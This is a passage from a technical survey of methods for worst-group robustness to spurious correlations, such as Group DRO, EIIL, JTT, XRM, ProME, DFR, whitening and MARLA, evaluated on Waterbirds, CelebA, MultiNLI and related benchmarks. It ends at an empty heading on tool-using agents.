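| DDB | 88.4 ± 1.8 | 78.2 ± 2.2 | 80.9 ± 4.6 |
| Generative randomisation | 92.5 ± 0.3 | 81.7 ± 2.2 | 87.4 ± 3.8 |

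On Waterbirds and NICO++, generative randomisation performs about as well as DFR, which only refits the final layer. The clearest gain from generative randomisation is on MetaShift, where it beat DFR by nine points and Group DRO by nearly fifteen. The prompts there produce images of cats outdoors and dogs indoors, which reweighting the original photographs could not do.

The generated images were not enough by themselves. Without the contrastive step, accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 89.6%, below the 91.6% listed for Group DRO without generated images. Careful fine-tuning mattered at least as much as the contrastive step. Removing the initial period of equal group weights lowered accuracy to 87.7%, and training every layer at the same speed lowered it to 85.8%.

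Other recent work tests generated or swapped images without group labels or without minority images in training. *SAGE* (2026) generates images without using group labels for training or validation. It beat the next best method that used no group labels by 0.8 points on Waterbirds, 7.7 on CelebA and 5.6 on MetaShift. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes a version of Waterbirds with no minority images in training. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% with the full training set to 27.6% with this version, because it had no minority images to give weight to.

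### When the generator changes the object

If a generator alters the bird as well as the background, the original label may be wrong. These errors could also depend on the background, since a generator prompted for a lake might make a landbird look more like a duck. If this happened to 10% of the 7,364 generated landbirds over water, the training set would contain 736 apparent waterbirds over water labelled "landbird", alongside 3,166 real waterbirds over water. Only 81% of the birds over water that looked like waterbirds would then be labelled "waterbird", so the repainting would have created a new spurious correlation in the opposite direction.

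The contrastive step could make the damage worse. If a bird's feet or beak differed between two variants, the loss would favor features that don't depend on feet or beaks.

Pasting the original bird back prevents most such changes, but the pasted area is slightly smaller than the bird, so fine details at the edge may still come from the generator. The detector's final check confirms that a bird is present, not that its species is still recognisable. The study does not measure how often birds change or how much this reduces accuracy, but it lists sensitivity to the quality of the generated images as a limitation.

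DDB changes the object and keeps the background. It can turn a waterbird over water into a landbird over water, as long as the label changes too, but the new object may not be a convincing example of its class.

Both approaches require separating the object from the spurious attribute. In all three datasets in the generative randomisation study, the spurious attribute is the background, so an outline of the object is enough to separate them. In CelebA, where the label is hair colour, a generator that changes a woman's face into a man's may also change her hair colour, and therefore the correct label.

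## What can be done when the groups are not labelled?

When nobody has recorded the spurious attribute, researchers can use a first model's mistakes to guess which examples belong to minority groups, then use those guesses as group labels in a method such as IRM or Group DRO. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the better versions of this approach recover most of the gain in worst-group accuracy that true group labels provide. They work only if the first model has learned to rely on the spurious attribute, and many still use group labels in the validation data.

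### Inferring domains from a reference model

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed a method called EIIL with three steps:

1. Train a reference model, for example by ERM.
2. Keep that model fixed and divide the training examples into two domains so that the model violates the IRM condition as badly as possible.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the two domains, using IRM, Group DRO or another method that needs domains.

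The second step runs the IRM penalty in reverse. IRM keeps the domains fixed and looks for a model with small gradients, while EIIL keeps the model fixed and looks for domains with large ones. Each example $i$ has a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to domain $e$, and EIIL adjusts these probabilities to maximise

$$\Big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} q_i(e)\, \ell\big(w\,\Phi(x_i),\, y_i\big) \Big\|$$

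where $\Phi$ is the reference model and $N$ is the number of examples.

The earlier squared-error calculation for Colored MNIST shows how EIIL splits the data. Suppose the reference model is 0.7 × colour, the best predictor that uses colour alone. Scaling its output up slightly would change the loss at a rate of −0.21 on an image whose colour matches the label and +1.19 on an image whose colour does not. Colour matches the label in 85% of the images, so these contributions cancel over the whole dataset. A domain has the largest gradient when all its contributions have the same sign, so EIIL puts all the matching images in one domain and all the mismatched images in the other.

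| | Original domains | Inferred domains |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of colour | 80% and 90% | 100% and 0% |
| Accuracy of shape | 75% and 75% | 75% and 75% |
| Gradients, 0.7 × colour | +0.07 and −0.07 | −0.21 and +1.19 |
| Gradients, 0.5 × shape | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Total loss, 0.7 × colour | 0.51 | 1.49 |
| Total loss, 0.5 × shape | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Training on the original domains favours shape over colour only when the penalty weight exceeds about 24, whereas training on the inferred domains favours shape even without a penalty. The two inferred domains count equally in the total loss, so colour predicts the label correctly half the time and carries no information about it. Part of EIIL's benefit can therefore come from reweighting alone.

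Creager and colleagues prove that this split violates invariance as much as possible when the reference model uses only the spurious feature. On Colored MNIST, IRM had higher test accuracy with the inferred domains than with the original ones.

The choice of objective matters because a split can violate the invariance condition as much as possible and still be useless. If one domain held all the images with label 1 and the other all those with label 0, a red image would have a different label in each domain, which is the largest possible violation. But invariant training would be uninformative because each domain would contain only one label. The gradient objective rules out this split because the contributions of matching and non-matching images within each label cancel to zero.

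On Waterbirds, the reference model uses both the bird and the background, so the theorem does not apply exactly. EIIL still produced one domain mostly from the two majority groups and another mostly from the two minority groups. Worst-group accuracy was 18 points higher than with ERM.

### If the reference model has learned the core feature

Suppose instead that the reference model for Colored MNIST is 0.5 × shape. The rates become −0.25 when shape matches the label and +0.75 when it does not, so EIIL splits the images by whether shape matches the label. Shape is then 100% accurate in one domain and 0% in the other, while colour is 85% accurate in both. The new model would discard shape and learn colour, giving a test accuracy of about 10%.

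A small change to the dataset could cause this reversal. If 10% of the labels were flipped instead of 25%, shape would be 90% accurate and colour 85%. The best linear predictor using both cues would follow shape whenever they disagreed. EIIL would then again divide the images by whether shape was right, so the better first model would lead to a worse final model.

### Why pooled data cannot identify the shortcut

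The same difficulty applies to other algorithms, because two different situations can produce identical training data. The data in the table come from two sources of equal size, and the two cues' errors are independent within each source.

| | Colour is spurious | Shape is spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of shape in the two sources | 75% and 75% | 70% and 80% |
| Accuracy of colour in the two sources | 80% and 90% | 85% and 85% |
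| Pooled data: both cues right | 63.75% | 63.75% |
| Pooled data: only colour right | 21.25% | 21.25% |
| Pooled data: only shape right | 11.25% | 11.25% |
| Pooled data: neither right | 3.75% | 3.75% |

Once the sources are mixed, the two datasets have the same distribution, so collecting more examples would not distinguish them. Any procedure that receives only images and labels must treat them the same way. If the spurious cue is right only 10% of the time in the test data, a classifier that follows shape scores 75% in the first situation and 10% in the second, while one that follows colour scores 10% in the first and 85% in the second.

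Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, state the general requirement: finding invariant structure in pooled data takes an additional inductive bias, meaning an assumption built into the learning procedure. Several kinds of extra information or assumption can break the tie:

- **A record of the source.** Knowing which hospital or period each example came from would show that colour varies in the first situation and shape in the second.
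- **Simplicity bias.** Researchers can assume that a network learns the spurious feature first because it is easier. Colour is easier to learn than shape, so this assumption gives the right answer in the first situation and the wrong one in the second.
- **Human judgement.** Somebody can label the groups in a small validation set, or look at what a model uses and decide whether it is legitimate.

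Waterbirds is slightly easier in principle, because the bird predicts the label perfectly and the background only 95% of the time. If we assume that every label is correct and that the core feature determines it, then the core feature must be the bird. Without that assumption, a learning algorithm cannot tell a waterbird over land from a land photograph with the wrong label.

### Just Train Twice

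Just Train Twice (JTT) relies on simplicity bias and does not construct domains. It trains a first model by ERM for a short time and collects the set $E$ of training examples that the model misclassifies. It then trains a second model with a higher weight $\kappa$ on those examples:

$$\sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i(\theta) + \kappa \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i(\theta)$$

Training of the first model has to stop early, before the model fits every training example and leaves $E$ empty. The fully trained ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues classified every Waterbirds training image correctly.

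Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, derive how much of the error set belongs to minority groups. Let $\rho$ be the share of training examples whose attribute matches the label in the usual way, and let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the first model departs from the shortcut. Then

$$P(\text{minority} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

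For Waterbirds, $\rho$ is 0.95. If the first model departs from the background rule on 2% of images, minority images make up 72% of its errors. This share falls to 32% when the model departs on 10% of images, and to 5%, the same as in the whole training set, when it departs on 50%. The formula assumes that departures are equally common in majority and minority groups, which may not be true for a real network.

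The weight $\kappa$ also has to be chosen carefully. With $\varepsilon$ at 2%, the error set would contain about 235 minority images and 91 majority ones. If $\kappa$ were about 31, the background would match the label for half of the total weight, so it would carry little information about the label. At 20 the background would match the label for 57% of the weight, and at 50 for only 43%, which would create a mild correlation in the opposite direction. Researchers usually tune JTT by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels.

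Wrong class labels are a further problem. If 5% of the Waterbirds labels were flipped at random, a first model that followed the background exactly would misclassify about 228 majority images with wrong labels and 228 minority images with correct ones. Half of the error set would be mislabelled, and JTT would train hardest on those images as well as on the minority ones.

### Errors on held-out data

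XRM, a method by Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, avoids the need to stop training the first model before it memorises the training data. As Garg and colleagues describe it, XRM trains twin networks on separate halves of the training set and infers the domains from each network's confident mistakes on the half it did not see. A second method, such as Group DRO, then uses the inferred domains in training.

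Training each network on half the data suits small groups. Each would train on about 28 of the 56 waterbirds over land, and even if it memorised them, it could still misclassify the other 28. The ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues classified all of these birds correctly in training but misclassified 40% of its worst group at test time. At that rate, errors on held-out data would identify about 22 of the 56, while training errors would identify none.

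Wang and colleagues collected published worst-group accuracies, in per cent, for these methods:

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9 ± 2.4 | 46.9 ± 2.8 | 55.6 ± 0.6 |
| EIIL | Validation | 78.7 | 83.3 | 67.0 |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7 | 81.1 | 69.3 |
| XRM, then Group DRO | None | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.2 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4 ± 1.1 | 88.9 ± 2.3 | 70.0 ± 2.0 |

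XRM used the fewest labels of the three group-inference methods and had the best results. It came within about three points of Group DRO on Waterbirds and roughly equalled it on the other two datasets. However, the figures come from separate studies with different tuning, and the table gives no standard deviations for EIIL, JTT or XRM.

Published results for EIIL on Waterbirds differ. Garg and colleagues list 87.3%, nearly nine points higher than the figure in the table. The 18-point gain reported by Creager and colleagues fits the lower figure better, since ERM networks in comparable experiments scored between 60% and 64%.

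### Turning easy and hard examples into classes

Garg and colleagues' method, the neural classification tree, keeps the inferred groups as part of the classifier. On Waterbirds, a network first trains for one epoch to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The method then splits each class into an "easy" node for the images the network got right and a "hard" node for those it got wrong. In the second round, the network trains to choose among these four nodes, and a third round can split them again. At test time, the node with the highest output gives both the predicted class and a guess at the group.

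After the second round, the hard landbird node received 82% of landbirds over water, and the hard waterbird node received 74% of waterbirds over land. The easy nodes kept about 90% of the images in each majority group.

The method uses no group labels, even for validation. In place of worst-group accuracy, it uses the lowest validation accuracy among the predicted nodes to choose its depth and settings. On Waterbirds, its true worst-group accuracy rose from 18.6% after the first round to 88.0 ± 0.9% for the final model, close to XRM's score. On CelebA it reached 86.1 ± 0.9%, three points below XRM.

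Garg and colleagues also list two methods that find groups by clustering, without group labels. ExMap, which clusters maps of the image regions that influence a model, scored 92.5% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. GEORGE, which clusters the network's features, scored 76.2% and 53.7%. Inferring groups from errors is therefore not clearly better than inferring them from explanations, at least on these datasets.

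The tree did not improve on ERM in a version of MNIST where the rare group was not hard to classify. The task was to tell digits 0–4 from digits 5–9, and the training set had only 5% of the usual number of eights. ERM already had a worst-group accuracy of 93.9%, so the first round classified many of the eights correctly and put them in the easy node. The tree scored 93.7 ± 2.5%. On a five-class Colored MNIST where colour matched the class for 99.5% of training images, ERM scored zero, the tree 72.9% and Group DRO 78.5%.

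### ProME

Wang and colleagues argue that a partition from a separate reference model can become a poor match for the network being trained. ProME takes its domains from the network itself. After a few epochs of ERM, it computes the average feature vector of each class, called a prototype, and gives each training example a margin:

$$s(x; y) = \cos\big(\phi(x), \mu_y\big) - \cos\big(\phi(x), \mu_{1-y}\big)$$

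Here $\phi(x)$ is the example's features, and $\mu_y$ and $\mu_{1-y}$ are the prototypes of its own class and the other class. A network that relies on background would place a waterbird over land near the landbird prototype, so its margin would be low. ProME puts the half of the data with the lowest margins in one domain and the rest in the other, then trains with the IRM and V-REx penalties.

Wang and colleagues illustrate their method on Waterbirds test images, where half of all birds have the unusual background. In the low-margin domain 68% of the images have it, compared with 1% in the other. The training set has only 240 such minority images out of 4,795, so even a domain with half of the training images and all of the minority ones would be only 10% minority. The reported accuracy of the training split implies that ProME comes close to this limit, putting about 96% of the minority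 images in the low-margin domain. The background rule is then about 90% accurate in that domain and over 99% accurate in the other, a much weaker contrast than in EIIL's ideal split.

ProME's second stage saves several versions of the network and refits the last layer of each on group-balanced validation data, as DFR does. It keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on that data. ProME therefore needs group labels for the whole validation set, both to refit the last layers and to choose a version. On Waterbirds, this set contains 133 waterbirds over land, more than twice the number in the training set.

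The final worst-group accuracy was 93.1 ± 0.3% on Waterbirds, 89.3 ± 0.5% on CelebA and 78.7 ± 0.2% on CivilComments. Published scores for DFR, which uses validation labels in the same two ways, were 92.9%, 88.3% and 70.1%, so the lead is large only on CivilComments.

Wang and colleagues' control experiments suggest that the inferred domains add little once the last layer has been refitted. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in per cent, from a separate set of runs.

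| Version of the first stage | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Margins from the network in training | 78.9 ± 3.6 | 90.3 ± 1.8 |
| Margins from a frozen reference model | 69.0 ± 3.4 | 90.6 ± 1.0 |
| Losses instead of margins | 81.2 ± 1.1 | 91.6 ± 1.2 |
| Margins, but no invariance penalty | 73.0 ± 1.0 | 90.7 ± 1.7 |

The version without a penalty is equivalent to ordinary training, because averaging the losses of two equal halves gives the average loss over all examples. It did as well as the full method after refitting. In shortened runs on CivilComments, the versions differed by ten points before refitting and by 0.3 afterwards. The inferred domains are therefore unlikely to explain ProME's lead of almost nine points over DFR on that dataset. The DFR score comes from another study, so differences in training or in the choice of saved network are more plausible causes.

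The validation labels made a far larger difference. Wang and colleagues kept ProME's features fixed and refitted the last layer. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.8% when they refitted it on balanced training data and 92.5% when they used balanced validation data. The gap was only two points on CelebA, whose smallest training group has 1,387 images.

### Group labels from model explanations

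Researchers can also ask a person to decide which features are spurious. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested this with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). For each image, SpRAy computes a map of what contributed to the model's prediction, then places images with similar maps close together. A person inspects the clusters, decides which reflect a shortcut, and labels the images accordingly.

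The test conditions were severe, as most of the datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation, with only ten in each minority group. SpRAy gave usable labels for five of the nine dataset versions. It worked almost perfectly on Squares, where the shortcut was the brightness of the background, and failed on both versions of CelebA in which gender was the shortcut. In a CelebA task where the opacity of a watermark predicted smiling, only six of the 30 images that SpRAy assigned to one minority group belonged there.

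SpRAy grouped some Camelyon17 images by a black bar across the picture and some CelebA images by background colour, features that nobody had intended to study. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the experimenters drew the cluster boundaries by hand, knowing which shortcut they were looking for. They doubt that a practitioner without this knowledge could repeat their results.

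The next table compares worst-group accuracy (%) with true labels and with SpRAy labels. "Symmetric" versions have two minority groups and "asymmetric" versions have one. Follicles is a medical dataset in which the size of an ovarian follicle is a misleading cue to its stage of growth.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR: true | DFR: SpRAy | Group DRO: true | Group DRO: SpRAy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
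| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 50.3 | 49.0 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 50.0 | 45.2 | 58.8 | 56.0 |
| CelebA smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 34.1 | 18.8 | 4.8 | 40.8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 60.5 | 57.5 | 75.6 | 38.6 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 59.3 |

SpRAy labels usually gave lower accuracy than true labels, and on Camelyon17 Group DRO with SpRAy labels was less accurate than the uncorrected model. Group DRO gained a lot on the smiling task, even though the SpRAy labels there were poor, but this is probably due to chance in model selection. The experimenters chose models by average accuracy across the validation groups, and with two images in a minority group, accuracy on that group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

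Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) replaces group labels with human judgements about altered images. A generator changes each image just enough to reverse the model's prediction, and a teacher decides whether the true class has changed. For example, if the generator reverses a smile classifier's prediction only by making a watermark bolder, the person is still not smiling, so CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. CFKD had the best average accuracy across groups on six of the nine dataset versions. On the asymmetric CelebA task with blond hair as the label, its worst-group accuracy was 67.9%, compared with 43.0% for Group DRO with true group labels.

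In these experiments, however, the teacher was a second network trained on data with equal group sizes. Building such a dataset requires the group labels that CFKD is meant to avoid, so the results show what the method could achieve with a reliable human expert. Even with this teacher, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2% on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, although it raised accuracy for the worst group from 9.2% to 45.9% on the symmetric version.

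## Do balanced data, a retrained last layer or better pretraining do as well?

Simple balancing and last-layer retraining do about as well as more elaborate methods on datasets such as Waterbirds and CelebA, where every group appears in training. Models trained in the ordinary way on such data usually learn the core features but give them too little weight. Balancing helps much less when the test data contain attribute values that were missing from the training data. Pretraining on larger and more varied data also raises worst-group accuracy, but a large pretrained model can still learn a new shortcut in later training.

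### Resampling and reweighting

Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups until every group is the same size as the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the data but samples examples from small groups more often, or gives them more weight in the loss. Either technique can balance classes instead of groups when the data has no labels for the spurious attribute.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared these options with ERM, JTT and Group DRO. They tried 50 random combinations of settings per method, ran each five times, and chose the settings and training epoch by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

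| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 73.5 |
| JTT | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 74.1 |
| Class subsampling | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 69.6 |
| Class reweighting | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 76.2 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 78.8 |
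| Group reweighting | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 78.4 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 80.5 |

Group subsampling came within 1.7 points of Group DRO's average accuracy across four datasets, although it kept only 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA. It also trained about seven times faster. Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI, and on the other three datasets group subsampling had the higher average, 82.2% compared with 81.3%.

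Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is an exception because negation words help the classifier with only a small share of the examples. The loss of data from subsampling, which keeps just 9,126 of the 206,175 examples, can't be the main reason, since reweighting keeps them all and did little better.

Class balancing needs no attribute labels, but it solves only part of the problem. In Waterbirds, 95% of each class still has its usual background after class balancing. The evidence needed therefore falls from 62:1 to 19:1 for waterbirds over land, but rises from 5.7:1 to 19:1 for landbirds over water. In CelebA, class balancing lowers the evidence needed for a blond man from 48:1 to about 8.5:1. Group balancing lowers all of these ratios to 1:1.

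Reweighting repeatedly shows the network the same few minority examples, so the network may memorise them. Subsampling avoids this problem. Idrissi and colleagues demonstrate the difference with a linear classifier that receives a core feature, a spurious feature at four times the scale, and 1,200 noise features. A classifier trained with ERM used the spurious feature for the majority groups and the noise features to memorise the minority examples. The classifier learned to use the core feature with subsampling, but with reweighting it did so only when training stopped early.

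*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data to make all groups the same size can lower the worst-group error. The proof covers classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, when extreme feature values are fairly common. In this case, a large group has more extreme examples than a small one, and these push the boundary towards the small group.

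### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, balance the data only for the final layer. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has three steps:

1. Train a network by ERM on the ordinary training data.
2. Subsample a held-out dataset so that all groups are equally large.
3. Keep the network's features fixed and fit a new final layer to the balanced data by logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights.

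The final layer sets how much each feature counts towards a class, as *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) explains. DFR can therefore reduce the influence of the background without changing the features.

The held-out data are usually the validation set. After balancing, it contains 532 images in Waterbirds and 728 in CelebA. The new layer has more weights than there are images to train it on, so the penalty matters.

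DFR's published worst-group accuracies are within 1.5 points of Group DRO's on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, although Group DRO needs attribute labels for the whole training set. However, the balanced data have to be held out. Kirichenko and colleagues found that refitting the last layer on the training data worked much less well, and Wang and colleagues later found the same with ProME's features.

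### What ERM has already learned

To find out why DFR works, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks by ERM on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background. They tested each network on ordinary images and on images of the same kinds of bird against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Training images | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
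|---|---|---|
| Half of each class on its usual background | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% on the usual background | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% on the usual background | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

All four networks recognised birds on a grey background about equally well, including the one trained without any waterbirds over land. The correlation therefore changed how much a network relied on the background but barely affected how well it learned to recognise the birds themselves. Correlation is not the only cause of errors, however. The network in the last row was trained without backgrounds, so it could not have learned that water indicates a waterbird, but it still did poorly when backgrounds appeared.

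Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for an image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a waterbird contributes +3 to the score for "waterbird" and a land background contributes −4. The total is −1, so the network answers "landbird". Removing the background's contribution corrects the answer without the network learning anything new about birds.

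These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they may already have learned features useful for recognising birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore repeated the test without pretraining, on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half, as the spurious feature, and the object to classify in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, logistic regression on the network's features classified the object almost as accurately as a network trained without the digits. At 100%, this still worked when the bottom half showed other digits or clothes, but not when it showed cars and trucks, which are much harder to recognise than a 0 or a 1.

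Networks also sometimes discard key attributes towards the last layer, as Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. They fit the new classifier to selected features from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### The parallel claim in domain generalisation

Rosenfeld and colleagues made a similar claim about domain generalisation in 2022, in the paper that introduced domain-adjusted regression (DARE). According to Kirichenko and colleagues, the paper showed that ERM learns good features for new domains, because refitting the last layer on labelled target-domain data gives strong results.

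Retraining the last layer is practical under group shift, because a researcher can collect a few hundred balanced examples from groups that already exist. In domain generalisation, labelled examples from the target domain are unavailable by definition, so refitting the layer can show what the features contain but isn't a usable method. Rosenfeld and colleagues present it only as motivation for their own method, DARE, which does not use it.

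### Where a new classifier is not enough

Yang and colleagues tested how widely the claim holds across the 12 SubpopBench datasets. They trained the feature extractor and the classifier separately, each with ordinary sampling, balanced sampling or reweighting, and averaged the results across datasets with the same main kind of shift. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points.

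| Part balanced | Spurious correlation | Class imbalance | Attribute imbalance | Unseen attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | −0.3 | −0.2 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| Classifier | +8.1 | +11.9 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

Balancing the classifier produced all of the gain under spurious correlation and class imbalance, as the account of DFR predicts. Neither kind of balancing helped with unseen attributes, because reweighting the training data cannot add examples with those attributes.

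The results for attribute imbalance are harder to interpret. SubpopBench hides the attributes by default, so balancing the data means balancing the classes. MultiNLI's three classes are already equal in size, so balancing them changes almost nothing. Yang and colleagues take the 1.1-point gain as evidence that better features would help, but a test that balanced the attribute would be more informative.

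Without any attribute labels, DFR reached a surprising 89.0% on Waterbirds, while classifier retraining (CRT), which refits on class-balanced training data, reached 76.3%. DFR probably benefited from the validation set's balanced backgrounds, because balancing the classes there also balances the groups. On CelebA, whose validation set is as skewed as its training set, DFR scored 73.7% and CRT 69.6%.

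Methods that change the representation, such as IRM or feature matching, can therefore improve little on DFR when every group occurs in training and some group labels are available. A fair test would compare such a method with an ERM network whose last layer is refitted on the same labels. In a comparison of this kind, ProME's inferred domains no longer gave it an advantage. Better features help more when the test contexts are missing from training, as in the shelf version of MetaShift, where generative randomisation clearly beat DFR.

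### Whitening the features

A new last layer can also rely less on shortcuts without any balanced data. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, study linear classifiers fitted to a network's features, which they call linear probes. When such a classifier can separate the training data perfectly, logistic regression tends towards the separating solution with the smallest weights. That solution minimises

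$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the features in direction $k$, and $v_k$ is the weight on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance. A direction with a variance of 25 is thus 25 times cheaper to use than one with a variance of 1. If the background varies more strongly in the features than the bird does, the classifier will prefer the background.

Whitening removes this preference. It centres the features, rotates them so that they are uncorrelated, and divides each by its standard deviation, which makes every $\lambda_k$ equal to 1. Dividing by a very small standard deviation magnifies noise, so Holstege and colleagues first adjust the estimated variances.

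They also derive a formula for the resulting weights in a simple model with more noise features than examples. In their simulation, the spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and has five times the scale of the core feature. With these values, the formula implies that the core feature contributes about 0.97 to a typical score after whitening, and the spurious feature about 0.02.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points. Scaling each feature separately without removing correlations did worse than no preprocessing. Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. Adding whitening to DFR helped only on Waterbirds.

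Whitening needs no group labels, but it assumes that the spurious feature has high variance. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation, the spurious feature in MultiNLI, may not. If the core feature had the higher variance, whitening would remove an advantage that helped the classifier.

### Correcting only the directions where errors occur

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces MARLA, a method that limits how far the final layer can change. MARLA first trains a network by ERM on 80% of the training data. It then weights each example in the remaining 20% in proportion to $\exp(\gamma(1-p))$, where $p$ is the network's probability for the true label. With $\gamma = 5$, an example with $p = 0.1$ has 55 times the weight of one with $p = 0.9$.

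MARLA finds the $k$ directions in which the weighted features vary most, collects them in a matrix $V_k$, and adds a correction to the network's original scores $f(x)$:

$$f(x) + A^\top V_k^\top \Phi(x)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the feature vector, and the small matrix $A$ is the only part that MARLA trains. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent when no group labels are available for training or validation.

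| Dataset | ERM | DFR, balanced by class | MARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 89.0 ± 0.2 | 90.1 ± 0.1 |
| CelebA | 57.6 ± 0.8 | 73.7 ± 0.8 | 82.8 ± 0.5 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 ± 1.2 | 64.4 ± 0.1 | 71.6 ± 0.7 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 63.8 ± 0.0 | 69.7 ± 0.1 |
| CheXpert | 41.7 ± 3.4 | 75.8 ± 0.3 | 75.3 ± 0.4 |

The ERM and DFR scores are identical to SubpopBench's, so differences in tuning may explain part of MARLA's lead. An unrestricted update of the final layer is a more direct comparison. It scored 82.0% on Waterbirds and 56.4% on CheXpert, so the restriction itself helps.

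The study also includes GRACE, a registry of patients with acute heart disease, where ERM already had a worst-group accuracy of 93.3%. MARLA scored 94.2%, a difference within the noise, while JTT fell to 67.2%. A method that concentrates on errors can greatly reduce worst-group accuracy when the original model has no large weakness to correct.

MARLA can't recover features that the network doesn't represent. It also uses low confidence to identify neglected groups, so wrong labels can cause errors, as they can with JTT.

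### Which groups to collect more data from

Full balance is not always necessary, because the attribute can carry no information about the label even when the groups are very unequal in size, as in the earlier X-ray scanner example.

In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) systematically compare balanced data with other mixes of groups. They model each group's features with a normal distribution and can calculate the best linear classifier for any mix. In their main example, balanced data gave an adjusted accuracy (the plain average of the group accuracies) of 92.1%, and the best tenth of nearly 118,000 other mixes all reached at least 91.8%.

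The model also shows which small change to the mix of groups would raise adjusted accuracy the most. Researchers can apply this to real data if they know the current group proportions and can estimate how easily the network separates each attribute. The recommended change differs most from simple balancing when nearly all the data belong to one class.

Pan and colleagues then added and removed images and comments under a fixed budget. On all four datasets, accuracy improved faster when they followed the calculated direction than when they moved towards balance. But they chose starting points where the theory predicted a large difference, so the typical benefit is probably smaller.

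They also resampled a synthetic version of Waterbirds to match the calculated mix. Worst-group accuracy rose from 36.6% with balanced oversampling to 54.1%. For subsampling they report a rise from 83.7% to 84.8%, but the 83.7% can't be right as printed. The adjusted accuracy beside it is 77.7%, and that is an average of group accuracies, so it can't be lower than the worst group's accuracy.

### Pretraining data and model size

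Yang and colleagues compared image networks pretrained on the standard ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21K and the still larger SWAG dataset. Worst-group accuracy rose consistently and significantly as the pretraining dataset grew. In most of their experiments, pretraining on labelled images also beat self-supervised pretraining, which needs no labels.

The effect of the network itself is less clear. Yang and colleagues found mixed results comparing ResNets with vision transformers, and the basic version of BERT was already competitive with other language models. On Spawrious, the larger ResNet helped ERM but not MMD-AAE. A larger network is therefore a less reliable fix than varied pretraining data.

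Pretraining has not removed the problem either. In the MARLA comparison, ERM used a pretrained ResNet-50 on CelebA and a pretrained BERT on CivilComments, and each network still misclassified more than a third of the examples in its worst group. But both networks are small by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about the largest models.

### Spurious cues in tool-using agents

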